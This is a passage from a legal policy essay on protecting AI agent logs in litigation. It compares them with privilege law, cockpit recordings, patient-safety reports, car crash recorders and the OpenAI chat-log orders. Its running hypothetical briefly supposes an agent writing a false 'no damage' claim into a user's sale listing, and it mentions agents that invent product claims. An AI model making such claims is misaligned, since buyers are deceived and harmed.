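Because the bill applies the rules for human professionals, their exceptions would probably apply too. The most important is the crime-fraud exception, which removes protection from communications that a client uses to further a crime or fraud. It's less clear whether a therapist's duty to warn a possible victim would carry over, since the bill puts no duty on the AI or its provider. The bill might have covered notes like Heppner's in an Arizona court, but not in his federal criminal case, where federal privilege law applies. It would not have helped Mara, because she asked the kind of question people ask a bicycle mechanic, and those conversations aren't privileged.

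Roth and Wexler, in *AI Privilege and the Legal Services Crisis*, think the law already protects some of these conversations. Attorney-client privilege can cover a client's exchange with an interpreter or accountant if the client needs that person's help to get legal services. Under the leading case, *United States v. Kovel*, the test is whether the outsider is "necessary, or at least highly useful". Roth and Wexler show that courts have applied this test even when the client chose the outsider. This is a good reply to Judge Rakoff's point that Heppner had used Claude on his own initiative. A client who used a chatbot to organise facts for a meeting with a lawyer might pass the test. Roth and Wexler accept that Heppner might still have failed it, and they want courts to keep access to prompts like those of a suspect in Florida who asked ChatGPT how to conceal a killing.

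People without lawyers can't use that argument, because there are no legal services for the chatbot to assist. *Confidentiality of AI Conversations* (Vyas, 2026) addresses their situation, citing figures that 145,970 of the 344,567 civil cases filed in federal district courts in 2021 involved someone without a lawyer. Vyas would give these people the strong work product protection that covers a lawyer's opinions, and extend it to the AI's answers. If that protection failed, judges could still exclude the conversations at trial under Rule 403, which applies when the risk of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs the value of the evidence, but the other side would already have read them.

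### Whether an agent's user meets the conditions for a privilege

Courts are reluctant to create new privileges because each one keeps relevant evidence out of court. In *Against an AI Privilege*, Robbins finds that recognised privileges share four features: a trusting human relationship, an enforceable duty on the listener to keep the secret, communication for the protected purpose, and a public interest that outweighs the lost evidence. He argues that conversations with AI have none of them.

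AI systems plainly fail the first condition. Robbins compares a chatbot to a calculator, which can do an accountant's sums, though nobody proposes a privilege for calculators. But this condition mostly describes the privileges that courts have accepted so far. The classic test, by the evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore, also involves a relation between the parties, but it requires that the community want to foster that relation and that confidentiality be essential to it. It doesn't require a licence or an oath.

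The lack of an enforceable duty is a weaker objection, because legislators could create one. Robbins points out that providers can change their terms of service, which they couldn't do with a statute. Genasci Smith and colleagues have already proposed making agent companies fiduciaries.

Protecting conversations according to their purpose is a serious problem, and agents make it worse. A meeting with a lawyer is usually about law, but in ten minutes Mara gave her agent a business instruction, asked it a mechanical question and approved an advertisement, while it read an email from her clinic. Robbins considers special settings such as a "legal mode" and expects people to relabel ordinary material to protect it. Courts would then have to determine the true purpose of enormous numbers of conversations.

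Robbins is also right that nobody has demonstrated the public benefit of an AI privilege. When the Supreme Court recognised a privilege for psychotherapy in *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), every state already had one in some form, and clinicians agreed that treatment depended on confidentiality. There is no such consensus about AI, and people already confide in chatbots without a privilege. That may be because they don't know the risk, but the burden of proof is on those who want to exclude evidence. Roth and Wexler note that a federal judge could create an AI privilege under the *Jaffee* test, but Laura Abelson, a law professor who specialises in evidence, told Waldvogel and De Vynck that courts were very unlikely to find such conversations privileged without new legislation.

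Even a broad privilege would leave much of what an agent does unprotected. Privilege covers communications but not, as Roth and Wexler explain, conduct that a lawyer merely witnesses. By the same logic, a privilege could protect what Mara confided to her agent but still let the buyer obtain records of the agent's mailbox search, its listing and her click on "Approve". Her instruction to sell the bicycle would be a borderline case, because it was a private message but also the first step in a public sale.

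Robbins would prefer statutes that limit what companies collect, how long they keep it and what else they do with it, with independent audits and narrow access under a judge's supervision. For lawsuits, he would rely on tools judges already have, such as protective orders, redaction and private review. This is quite close to the middle view. The weakness is that judges and lawyers don't have to use those tools. They were available in the case of R.K.C., the boy who sued over social media addiction, but some of his chats still reached the public record.

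### Cockpit recordings

For decades, cockpit microphones have recorded airline pilots so that investigators can study accidents. ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, acknowledges in its guidance that pilots may see this as an invasion of privacy that other professions don't face. People who delegate work to an AI agent now face similar recording, but without the limits on its use that pilots got in return.

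Under Annex 13 to the main aviation treaty, the country that investigates an accident must not release the cockpit recording for any purpose other than the investigation, unless a designated authority decides that the reasons for disclosure outweigh the likely harm to that investigation or future ones. IFALPA's *Use of Flight Recorders* (2023), a position paper from the international pilots' federation, quotes the rule and the reason for it, that people who fear prosecution or discipline may stop cooperating with investigators. An ICAO summary adds that the authority should be satisfied that the record is necessary to determine a material fact. IFALPA wants to delete the exception, so that no court could get a recording.

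In the United States, Congress kept an exception and attached a procedure to it. Under the U.S. Code, a party to a lawsuit can't get a cockpit recording through ordinary discovery. The judge must first listen to it in private and decide two things:

1. The published transcript, with anything else the party has obtained from it, doesn't give that party enough information for a fair trial.
2. The party needs the recording itself to have enough information for a fair trial.

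If the judge allows disclosure, they must issue a protective order that limits use of the recording to that case and keeps it from anyone who doesn't need it. A court that admits the recording as evidence must also seal it.

Another section of the U.S. Code forbids the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, from releasing the audio of the crew but requires it to publish the parts of the transcript it considers relevant. The law therefore gives the most protection to the sound of the crew's voices and anything they said that was unrelated to the crash. Congress also barred the use of the Board's accident reports in lawsuits for damages, so courts can't use the investigators' conclusions to decide who pays.

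A judge applied the test in a case over the February 2009 crash near Clarence Center, New York. Nemsick (2010), in *Court Orders Production of Audio Recording of Cockpit Voice Recorder*, reports that the airline opposed disclosure, partly to protect the privacy of the crew and their families. The judge listened to the recording and found small errors in the transcript, notes out of sequence and insertions by the editors. The judge also thought that tone and volume might reveal the crew's state of mind, and ordered disclosure under a protective order. Disclosure posed little risk to the investigation because the Board had finished its work. In the ruling, the judge called the recorder "often the only piece of neutral evidence" in such a case.

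A judge can also release only part of a recording. In a lawsuit over United Flight 93, which crashed after hijackers seized it on 11 September 2001, a family received only the portions directly relevant to its claim, including a hijacker's announcement of a bomb and the sounds of a struggle, according to Courthouse News. In both cases the statute did more to limit how much was heard, and by whom, than to keep the recordings from the plaintiffs altogether. Mara could expect much the same from a similar law for agents.

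Protection also depends on everyone who holds a copy. Flight Safety Foundation describes how the final cockpit audio from a 2008 Spanair crash leaked to the Spanish media and ended up on the internet. Many countries have no firm rule protecting such recordings from other uses. SKYbrary (2020), an aviation safety reference site, gives a worldwide score of 48.91% in October 2020 on whether national legislation provides this protection.

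### Patient-safety reports

American hospitals have much stronger protection for a different kind of record. A 2005 federal law lets a hospital or doctor report errors to a patient safety organisation, an outside body that studies them. According to HHS's *Understanding Confidentiality of Patient Safety Work Product*, the protection is meant to encourage people to report and analyse medical errors.

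The U.S. Code makes these reports and analyses privileged in civil, criminal and administrative cases. A patient who sues can't obtain them, and a licensing board can't use them to discipline a doctor. Most permitted disclosures don't end the privilege, so the material stays protected when someone passes it to another researcher. The statute sets a civil penalty of up to $10,000 for each act of knowingly or recklessly revealing identifiable material. The main exception is for criminal cases, where the material can be disclosed only if a judge reviews it in private and finds that it contains evidence of a crime, matters to the case and isn't reasonably available elsewhere.

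The protection doesn't cover the patient's medical record, billing information or any other original record, and sending a copy to a patient safety organisation doesn't make the original privileged. The injured patient can still show what the nurse gave and when, but can't read the hospital's later discussion of why it happened.

An agent's log looks much more like the medical record than the later discussion, because the software creates it during the work. If Congress copied this law for agents, the buyer could still demand Mara's log, but the privilege would cover the provider's own study of why its agent invents claims about second-hand goods. Engineers might then write more honestly, but Mara would lose access to a document that could show the false listing wasn't her idea. A law modelled on patient safety could therefore do more to protect AI companies from their users than to protect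 users from anyone else.

The hospital law has one good idea for choosing who reads the logs. Patient safety organisations must have qualified staff and work with more than one hospital or doctor, and they can't be health insurers. Aviation has the Safety Board, but US law has no equivalent for agents. The researchers who studied the attack on Hugging Face could read only what OpenAI gave them.

### Evidence that protection increases reporting

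Both sets of rules rest on a prediction that people will report or cooperate more if the record can't hurt them. Some of the support for this prediction comes from interested parties. After a Comair plane crashed at Lexington, Kentucky, in 2006, plaintiffs asked for reports the airline had collected through a voluntary safety programme. Comair warned that the programme would "wither and die" without a privilege. Holland & Knight's *Court Holds Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) Materials Not Protected by Privilege* (2008) reports that the judge was unconvinced, required disclosure under a confidentiality order and told the airline to take its argument to Congress or the aviation regulator. US airlines still run such programmes, so Comair's prediction was at least too strong.

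Denmark's experience is better evidence that protection encourages reporting. In 2001 it introduced confidential reporting for air traffic controllers and stopped punishing those who reported their mistakes. The air traffic service received about 980 reports in the first year, compared with about 15 the year before. But the new law also made reporting compulsory, so the increase can't be attributed to immunity alone.

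American pilots have a similar arrangement. NASA has collected their confidential reports since 1976, and a pilot who breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days can usually avoid the regulator's penalty. The immunity doesn't cover crimes or accidents, and it doesn't stop an injured person from suing. The 2005 law gives hospital staff more modest protection by forbidding employers to sack or demote them for reporting in good faith.

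These schemes all reward a person for recording something that would otherwise stay unknown. An agent's software writes its log whether or not Mara wants it to, so no reward is needed. The case for protecting the log has to rest on something else, such as the risk that users will otherwise tell their agents less or switch off logging when they can. Immunity for self-reporting fits the provider better. A company that discovers that its agent has been inventing descriptions could tell a regulator and the affected buyers in exchange for a smaller penalty. If the immunity also blocked the buyers' claims, the buyers would go uncompensated so that the company had a reason to report.

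### When the log is the only record

Restricting a log can deprive an injured person of proof. Supporters reply that the restriction covers only the record, and that the facts can still be proved by other means. The buyer can have an expert examine the frame, submit the listing as evidence and question Mara under oath about the crack. She can't refuse to answer just because she discussed the crack with her agent.

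Southwest Airlines used a version of this reply after one of its planes overran a runway at Burbank, California, in 2000. It argued that the plaintiffs didn't need the cockpit recording because they could question the pilots and air traffic controllers. Chapman (2002), in *McCoy v. Southwest Airlines Co*, ordered the airline to produce it. She found that the recording was one of the few neutral pieces of evidence, and that witnesses might remember events in ways that suited them. Similarly, if Mara testifies that she never noticed the crack, the log may be the only evidence that she did.

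The reply is even weaker for an agent's actions. An event that someone discusses with a chatbot usually leaves traces elsewhere, just as a plane crash leaves wreckage and radar data. But an agent may act without a witness, and the log may be the only trace of what it did. In Mara's case, the log is the only trace of how the words "no damage" got into her listing.

A workable restriction would therefore treat actions and conversations differently. Records of what the agent did and what the user approved would remain open to ordinary discovery, as medical records are. A judge would release a passage from the conversation or the agent's written reasoning only if it was necessary to establish a disputed fact, a test like the one for cockpit recordings. The user should also be free to disclose the record, but not only the parts that help her.

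Under this rule, the buyer would get the draft listing and the approval. If Mara admitted under oath that she had seen the crack, the buyer would probably not need to see her question. If she denied seeing it, the judge would probably release the question, along with her request for an honest description and the agent's reassurance, since the question alone would be misleading. The email from the clinic would stay private, as would the agent's guess about her motives, which proves very little. Mara would keep much of her privacy but could not count on winning by lying.

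Judges would need a lot of time to apply the rule. A judge can listen to a cockpit recording in an afternoon, but an agent might hold years of conversations, and no judge will read them all for a dispute over a $400 bicycle. The buyer would have to ask for a narrow period, such as the ten minutes in which Mara and her agent prepared the sale. Long records also raise the risk of misuse. IFALPA wants cockpit recorders to keep only the current flight because longer recordings expose crews to more of it.

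## Do legal limits on recorded data hold? The evidence from cars

Airline pilots are a small profession with strong unions, so the rules that protect their recordings may not show how well the law would protect ordinary people. Car drivers are a better test. Almost every new car has a device that records what the driver did just before a crash, and the police, an insurer or a stranger injured in the crash may want to read it. The United States and the European Union have both passed laws that limit who can read this data and why.

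### What a crash recorder saves

An event data recorder is a memory, usually in the computer that controls the airbags, that saves technical data from the seconds around a crash. While the car is running, the recorder holds only the last few seconds of data, continually replacing old data with new. It saves the data if an airbag inflates or the impact is severe enough. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), also requires in its rule *Event Data Recorders* (2024) that the recorder lock the data after an airbag inflates, so that later events can't overwrite it.

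US carmakers don't have to install recorders, but any recorder they install must save at least 15 kinds of data, including speed, braking and throttle. NHTSA estimates that 99.5% of light vehicles from the 2021 model year have one. *Automobile Event Data Recorders, and the Future of the Fourth Amendment* (Harper, 2020) points out that the federal definition of a recorder excludes sound and video. The owner's manual must warn that the police may get access to the data.

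*The People v. Elva Diaz* (2013), a California Court of Appeal case, shows what five seconds of recorded data can contain. Five seconds before Diaz's Chevrolet Tahoe hit another car, it was travelling at 84 miles per hour, with the brake on and her foot off the accelerator. Two seconds later it had slowed to 77. She then pressed the accelerator increasingly hard, reaching 94% one second before the impact, when the speed was 76. The brake was off at all four later readings. Those numbers can be very useful to a prosecutor, but they don't show where Diaz had been, whom she knew or what she was thinking.

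NHTSA is changing its recording standard from 5 seconds of data at 2 samples per second to 20 seconds at 10 samples per second. Counting the sample at the start, each measurement will have 201 samples per crash instead of 11. The change affects seven measurements, three of which (speed, throttle and braking) are compulsory.

Carmakers were supposed to meet the new standard by September 2027. They objected that some models would need more memory and backup power, and that they might have to switch some recorders off if they couldn't redesign them in time. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026), a rule published in May, therefore phases the change in. It will apply to 25% of a manufacturer's recorder-equipped vehicles built in the year from 1 September 2028, 50% the next year, 75% the year after, and all of them from 1 September 2031. Small manufacturers have until 2032. NHTSA estimates that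 the upgrade will cost between $0.87 and $2.20 per recorder, so cost will do little to limit how much is recorded.

The change was meant to improve safety. Researchers at Virginia Tech found that five seconds of data missed when the driver began to steer in 80% of rear-end crashes and 64% of intersection crashes. Twenty seconds would cover what the driver did in about 90% of the cases they studied. But a record long enough to explain a crash can also show who was to blame. NHTSA says the longer record could show that a driver ran a red light or a stop sign, if investigators combine it with information about the road.

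One anonymous commenter asked NHTSA for clear limits on who else could get recorder data. The agency answered that recorders don't have to store anything that identifies a person, that they overwrite their data unless there is a crash, and that the federal Driver Privacy Act already restricts access.

### The Driver Privacy Act of 2015

Congress passed the Driver Privacy Act as part of the same 2015 law that told NHTSA to reconsider how long recorders should record. The Act makes the data in a recorder the property of the car's owner or, if the car is leased, the person leasing it. Nobody else may access the data unless one of five exceptions in the U.S. Code (2015) applies:

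1. **Court authorisation.** A court or an administrative authority authorises the retrieval. The data must then meet that body's normal standards for evidence.
2. **Consent.** An owner or lessee agrees in writing, electronically or in an audio recording. Signing up for a subscription that describes how the data will be retrieved and used also counts.
3. **Federal investigations.** Federal crash or safety-defect investigators retrieve the data and don't disclose who the owner is.
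4. **Medical emergencies.** Somebody needs the data to decide whether to send medical help, or to assist it.
5. **Safety research.** Researchers use the data without disclosing the owner's identity or the vehicle's identification number.

The exceptions for investigators and researchers resemble the use restrictions that people have proposed for agents, because they let experts study crashes without exposing drivers. The exception for courts is much wider, because the Act has no fair-trial test like the one for cockpit recordings and doesn't limit what litigants may do with the data afterwards. The Act also sets no penalty for violations and doesn't require courts to exclude unlawfully obtained data. In practice, it requires police or an injured person to ask a court for access if the owner won't agree.

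Giving the right to the owner also leaves some drivers with no protection. Hirst Applegate, a law firm that investigates crashes in Wyoming, notes that the Act requires the consent of "an owner", who need not be the person who owned the car when it crashed. An insurer that pays for a wrecked car usually takes ownership of it, and could then presumably consent on its own. Someone driving a borrowed car or a company van has no say. If Congress gave the rights over an AI agent's log to whoever pays for the agent, an employee whose employer supplies the agent would have no say either.

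Seventeen states had their own recorder laws by late 2019. California's and New York's are close to the federal one. The Maine Legislature left in place drivers' contractual duty to cooperate with their insurers, so a driver who refuses to share the data may still lose cover. Another Maine bill would have banned recorder data from civil and criminal cases once the car's original warranty had expired. This would have been a real limit on use, but a strange one, because a car's age doesn't affect whether a court needs the evidence.

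### Three rulings on police downloads

American police routinely read crash recorders. Harper cites a 2009 survey of Texas police departments, which downloaded the data in 66% of fatal or potentially fatal crashes, 41% of those with serious injuries and 2% of those with minor ones. Prosecutors have used the data to support charges ranging from drunk driving to murder. For years, highway patrols in Missouri and California downloaded it without a warrant as standard practice.

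Drivers challenged police downloads of their cars' recorded data under the Fourth Amendment, and state courts disagreed about whether a download is a search. The court in *Diaz* held that the police had not violated the amendment, but the courts in *State of Florida v. Charles Wiley Worsham, Jr* (Gross, 2017) and *Mobley v. State* (Blackwell) held that they had.

| | *Diaz* (California, 2013) | *Worsham* (Florida, 2017) | *Mobley* (Georgia, 2019) |
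| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The crash | A drunk driver on the wrong side of the road killed an 18-year-old | A high-speed crash killed the driver's passenger | A driver hit a car that was pulling out of a driveway and killed both people in it |
| The download | More than a year later, from an impounded truck | Twelve days later, from an impounded car | At the scene, before the police towed the cars |
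| Did police need a warrant? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Main reason | The public could see the car's speed and braking | The data is hidden and hard to extract | An officer physically entered the car |

The California court reasoned that Diaz had no privacy in her speed or braking, because anyone by the road could have measured her speed with a radar gun and seen her brake lights. The court added that the truck was the instrument of the crime, so examining its recorder was like testing a murderer's van for bloodstains. It also thought the jury would have convicted her even without the data, because her blood alcohol was far over the limit and she admitted crossing two sets of double yellow lines.

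Another California appeal court had reached the opposite conclusion two years earlier, in *People v. Xinos*. Berkeley Technology Law Journal's *A California Privacy Right in Vehicle Data* (2011) describes the case, in which a drunk driver killed a pedestrian. The court found that the driver had a reasonable expectation of privacy in the recorder's data. A later order kept the decision out of the official reports, so *Diaz* became the state's precedent.

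Gross, writing for the Florida court, rejected *Diaz*. He argued that a recorder captures things nobody by the road can see, such as steering input and how fast the car rotates. He compared the recorder to a mobile phone, which the police generally need a warrant to search, and cited the Driver Privacy Act as further evidence that drivers can expect privacy. The dissenting judge replied that this recorder held no photographs, passwords or location history.

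The dissent is more convincing on the comparison with phones, and Gross himself conceded that a recorder holds less data than a phone and that the data is less personal. His other main argument, that the data is hard to get at, isn't convincing either. The standard equipment for reading a recorder cost about $7,300 when Harper wrote, but a driver's privacy shouldn't depend on the price of the equipment. The Act supports the ruling better because it shows that Congress thought outsiders should ask before reading the data.

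In *Mobley*, officers at the scene first thought the driver of the other car, a Corvette, had probably caused the crash by pulling out in front of Victor Mobley. Then an investigator got into Mobley's Dodge Charger, plugged in a reader and learned that Mobley had been driving at nearly 100 miles per hour. A judge convicted Mobley of vehicular homicide and sentenced him to 15 years, seven of them in prison.

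The Georgia Supreme Court reversed the judgment. Blackwell wrote that entering a private car to get information is a search, whatever the driver's expectations of privacy. He said he didn't need to decide whether drivers have such an expectation in recorder data, which he called a close question. He also mentioned that a car's data port might give access to other devices that hold location or phone data. The ACLU's *Georgia Supreme Court Rules Police Must Get Warrant to Access Personal Data* says more firmly that recorders connect to systems that can reveal phone contacts and detailed location history.

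Georgia's lawyers argued that the police would have got the data lawfully anyway, because an investigator obtained a warrant to seize the recorder the next day. Blackwell replied that nobody had been seeking a warrant at the time of the download. Police can nearly always get a warrant after a search, so accepting a late one would make the warrant requirement meaningless. The police also had no need to rush, because the airbags had inflated and the recorder had locked the data.

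The decision excluded evidence that had corrected a mistake by the police. Without the recorder, they might have gone on blaming a dead man for a crash that another driver's speed had helped to cause. But Blackwell assumed that the officers already had sufficient grounds for a warrant before they downloaded the data. If they had applied for one first, they could have obtained the same data and used it at trial.

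The limit on police held in Florida and Georgia, where courts enforced it and the prosecution lost evidence. But drivers didn't gain a right to keep the data out of court, and their protection came more from the Fourth Amendment than from the Driver Privacy Act. That protection is weaker against a private opponent, because judges don't normally exclude evidence from a civil case on Fourth Amendment grounds.

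### The European rule

The EU has gone further than the United States both in requiring recorders and in restricting their use. Its General Safety Regulation made them compulsory for new types of car from July 2022 and for all new cars from July 2024. They must run on a closed loop, overwriting their own storage and not identifying the car or its owner. They must anonymise the data and may not store the last four digits of the vehicle's identification number. National authorities may receive the data only for accident research and analysis, which includes approving vehicle types and components.

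Ritsema van Eck and Vellinga (2022), in *The New Car Safety Rules of the GSR*, approve of the aim but think the regulation contradicts itself. For example, it requires recorders to save the inputs of the car's safety systems, but requires driver-drowsiness monitors to delete their data immediately. It also requires sharing to comply with the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, although the GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous data. They would drop the clauses on anonymity and deletion, rely on the GDPR, and keep the clause that limits the data to accident research.

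A bigger problem is that anonymising the data does little for a driver whom the police can already identify. An officer who downloads data from a wrecked car at the roadside can read its number plate and see who is in it. Anonymity protects people whose data goes into a research database, but only the regulation's clause limiting what the data can be used for protects a suspect. The GDPR wouldn't add protection, because it doesn't cover criminal investigations by police and prosecutors. Separate EU rules do, and they allow processing that an investigation needs.

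The clause limiting what the data can be used for is also open to interpretation. A prosecutor could argue that working out who caused a crash is a form of accident analysis. Ritsema van Eck and Vellinga read the clause as limiting access to road safety authorities, which would exclude insurers, but they also write that the data could be useful to prosecutors and to the parties in civil cases. They cite no national court ruling on the point, and the requirement was only just taking effect when they wrote.

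In some countries, national law already runs counter to the EU limit. A French transport law of 2019 authorised the government to open crash-recorder data to police officers to determine who was responsible. Germany's code of criminal procedure lets investigators seize objects that may be evidence and makes no exception for recorders. German courts were also using other data from cars before the EU rule existed. In 2016 a court in Cologne convicted a man of negligently killing a cyclist with a BMW hired through a car-sharing service, after BMW supplied data about the journey. That data came from the car-sharing equipment, not an event data recorder, so the case suggests that prosecutors would look elsewhere in the car if they couldn't use the recorder, but it doesn't show that courts would ignore the EU limit.

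The European limit could also hurt the driver it is meant to protect. In the United States, an owner can download the data and use it to show that she braked in time. If only road safety authorities may have the data, and only for research, an innocent driver can't use it to defend herself. Mara would face the same problem if a law reserved her agent's log for safety engineers.

### Data that leaves the car

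The American and European rules were written for a crash recorder that stays in the car. Many cars now also send data to the manufacturer over a mobile connection, and some insurers collect similar data through a phone app or a plug-in device. This data, known as telematics, resembles an agent's log much more closely than a crash recorder's data does, because it covers every journey and a company holds it. Most of it falls outside the Driver Privacy Act, which covers only data in or from an event data recorder.

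Police have been asking for this data for years. In 2014, a warrant in New York required the telematics company SiriusXM to track a Toyota for ten days in an investigation into illegal gambling. Companies also volunteer information. After a Tesla Cybertruck exploded outside a hotel in Las Vegas on 1 January 2025, Tesla quickly gave the police data from the vehicle and video from its charging stations, which helped them retrace the driver's route. Tesla decided for itself how much to hand over, though few people would object here, since the driver was dead and the police feared a wider attack.

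How well a driver's location data is protected from the police depends largely on the car's brand. Most large carmakers signed voluntary privacy principles in 2014 that promised to require a warrant or court order before giving location data to the government. In 2024, Senators Ron Wyden and Edward Markey told the FTC that several of them weren't keeping the promise. Toyota, Nissan, Subaru, BMW and others said they would release location data in response to a subpoena, which doesn't need a judge's approval. General Motors, Ford, Honda, Stellantis and Tesla required a warrant or court order. Only Tesla had a policy of telling customers about such demands. Volkswagen released up to six days of location data for a subpoena but required a warrant for seven days or more. This policy seems to follow *Carpenter*, in which the Supreme Court ruled on seven days of phone location records and left shorter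 periods open.

The insurer Progressive has also told customers who use its Snapshot tracking programme that it won't use their data to resolve a claim without permission, but that it may disclose the data when the law requires. The first promise is worth having because it restricts the insurer's own use, but it doesn't stop an injured person's lawyer from getting the data with a valid subpoena.

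In March 2024 The New York Times reported that General Motors had been sharing data on its customers' driving with LexisNexis and Verisk, two data brokers that serve insurers. This is the best-documented misuse of telematics, and it didn't involve a court. Kenn Dahl, who drove a leased Chevrolet Bolt, asked LexisNexis for his file after his insurance premium rose by 21%. The file listed 640 trips that he or his wife had taken over six months, with start and end times, distances, and every instance of speeding or hard braking, but not where they had gone.

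General Motors stopped sharing the data with the two brokers within days of the report. In January 2025, the FTC accused the company of collecting precise locations, as often as every three seconds, and selling them along with driving data, without customers' informed consent. The FTC's order became final in January 2026. It bans the company from giving such data to consumer reporting agencies for five years and requires it to get consent before collecting the data, but it has no effect on warrants or subpoenas.

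The FTC was able to use its general power over unfair and deceptive business practices only because drivers hadn't properly agreed to the sale. If the company had described the sharing clearly and customers had clicked "Accept", the case would have been much harder to bring. The Driver Privacy Act has the same weakness, since it counts a subscription agreement as the owner's consent. If a law on agent logs allowed disclosure with consent, every provider would soon add a consent clause to its terms.

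### Truck drivers' logs

Most long-distance truck drivers in the United States have had to use an electronic logging device since December 2017. The device connects to the engine and records when the truck is moving, so officials can check whether the driver has exceeded the legal limit on working hours. It also records the truck's location at least once an hour during driving, to within about a mile, and less precisely when the driver uses the truck for personal trips.

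Congress set an unusually direct limit on how the data may be used. The Secretary of Transportation may use information from the device only to enforce motor carrier safety and related regulations, and must ensure that enforcement staff use it only to determine compliance with the rules on working hours. The Secretary must also protect the confidentiality of personal data revealed during enforcement. A group of independent truckers challenged the device requirement as an unreasonable search, but a federal appeals court upheld it in 2016. Trucking is a heavily regulated industry, and the court thought the programme reasonable given its safety purpose.

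The restriction strictly limits what transport officials can do with a truck driver's log, but it doesn't apply to people who sue, so drivers have hardly any protection from crash victims. Victims' lawyers regularly demand the logs, because a driver who had been at the wheel too long may have been too tired to drive safely. Courts had treated logs as ordinary evidence long before the electronic devices became compulsory. In *Ogin v. Ahmed* (2008), a federal judge in Pennsylvania allowed an inference that logs a trucking company had failed to keep would have hurt its case.

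That may be the right choice for trucks, since a tired driver can kill people and the victims need to prove the driver was tired. But an agent's user like Mara has little to fear from a transport regulator or its equivalent for agents. A law that only restricted safety officials to using the logs for their intended purpose would still let the buyer's lawyer read her question about the crack.

### From a few seconds to months of a person's affairs

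The car laws show most clearly that a law can control who has to ask for a record while doing little to control what happens after a court grants access. That is tolerable for drivers because, even under the new standard, a judge who authorises a download exposes only 20 seconds of technical data. A judge who did the same with Mara's log could expose her email, her health and months of her business. A law that worked well enough for cars would therefore be too weak for agents unless it also limited how much the judge could release.

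Some of the courts' reasons in the car cases apply to agent logs better than others. *Diaz* depended on what other people could see from the road. That fits Mara's advertisement, which anyone could read, but not the question she typed in private. *Worsham* relied partly on how hard the data was to extract, whereas a user can export an agent's log with a few clicks. *Mobley* helps Mara least, because the police don't need to enter anything of hers if they can get the log from her provider. She would then have to rely on the newer argument from *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* that people can keep their privacy in records a company holds.

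The design of crash recorders also protects drivers, because the devices discard almost all their data. They save data only when something has gone wrong, and a sensor can detect a crash in a fraction of a second. Agents have no equally reliable trigger. A failed payment or a security alert could prompt an agent to keep a permanent record, but nothing unusual happened on the morning that Mara's agent posted the listing. By the time the frame broke three weeks later, an agent that worked like a crash recorder would have long since overwritten the evidence.

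Car recorders and agent logs differ in the kind of data they hold as well as the amount. A recorder's figures come from sensors. An expert may have to interpret them, but they don't include a guess about why Diaz pressed the accelerator. An agent's log can include a guess about Mara's motives, and a rule that treats all recorded data alike would give that guess the same standing as a timestamp.

Finally, the government decides in public what the minimum record in a car must contain. Congress ordered a review of the five-second minimum in 2015, NHTSA proposed a longer one in 2022, companies and safety groups argued about it, and the last manufacturers won't have to comply until the 2030s. Carmakers can record more than the minimum, and some do, but drivers and their representatives at least had a chance to object to the change. An agent's provider can start keeping the agent's written reasoning,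 or store logs for longer, by changing a setting. A legal limit on who may read the log would then apply to a more revealing record than lawmakers had in mind.

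## Does deletion protect the user?

A crash recorder protects drivers mainly by overwriting nearly everything it records. An agent's user can seek the same protection by deleting the log, or by choosing a provider that deletes it automatically, since nobody can subpoena a deleted log. This works only if the provider really deletes the log and the user is still free to allow the deletion. The copyright litigation against OpenAI has tested the first condition on a very large scale.

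### The order to keep deleted chats

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles to build AI products. In April 2025 a dozen similar cases joined it before one federal judge in Manhattan, Sidney Stein (Hendrix 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). The publishers wanted ChatGPT's conversation logs to find out how often it reproduced their articles. Meanwhile, OpenAI kept deleting chats when users asked it to.

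Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles disputes over evidence in the case, at first refused to make OpenAI keep everything. In January 2025 she asked instead whether it could set aside or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. By May OpenAI still hadn't said whether it would. In an *Order* on 13 May, Wang (2025) directed OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even if the user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it.

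Wang worried that deleted chats might differ from the rest. In another *Order* three days later, Wang (2025) refused to reconsider and repeated an example from the January hearing, in which a user gets Times articles out of ChatGPT without paying, hears about the lawsuit and asks OpenAI to delete the evidence. If such users deleted more than others did, a sample of the surviving chats would understate the copying. In June Stein called this a "permissible inference" about some users, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025). The inference is fair, but the order also covered everyone who had deleted a chat about an illness or a divorce.

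OpenAI objected in a filing that the order threatened the privacy of hundreds of millions of people (*The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al*, OpenAI, 2025). Judge Wang had already told the company that the order was "not forever" and that the data wouldn't become public, as Bloomberg Tax reported in *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025).

According to *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (Lightcap, 2025), the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, as well as developers who connect their software to OpenAI's models through its API. It did not cover the Enterprise and Edu versions, or API customers whose contracts say that OpenAI stores nothing (zero data retention). Private users therefore lost control over deletion while the largest customers kept it. The order could also have affected people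 whose agent came from a small developer with an ordinary API account, and those people might not have known that OpenAI was involved.

On 9 October 2025 Wang approved an agreement that ended the general duty as of 26 September. Maatman, Donoho and Ryan (2025), in *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, report that OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and had to continue preserving data for selected accounts. Lightcap says the stored data dates from April to September 2025 and that only a small legal and security team can open it. A chat that an American deleted in June 2025 may therefore still exist.

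### The order to hand over 20 million chats

The publishers also asked to read chats, first 1.4 billion in May 2025 and then 120 million, before accepting OpenAI's offer of a sample of 20 million. In October OpenAI said it would search the sample and hand over only the chats that involved the publishers' work. The publishers themselves estimated that share at 0.001% to 0.006%, or 200 to 1,200 chats. Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million. She reasoned that chats unrelated to the news also mattered, because OpenAI argues that its copying was fair use, and that defence depends partly on what people use ChatGPT for.

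Stein upheld her orders on 5 January 2026. Data Privacy and Security Insider, a legal blog, lists the three safeguards that satisfied both judges:

1. **A smaller sample.** The plaintiffs would get 20 million chats out of tens of billions.
2. **De-identification.** OpenAI would remove names and other identifying details first.
3. **A protective order.** An existing order limited how anyone could use evidence from the case.

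The ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* quotes Stein as saying that Wang "adequately balanced" privacy against relevance.

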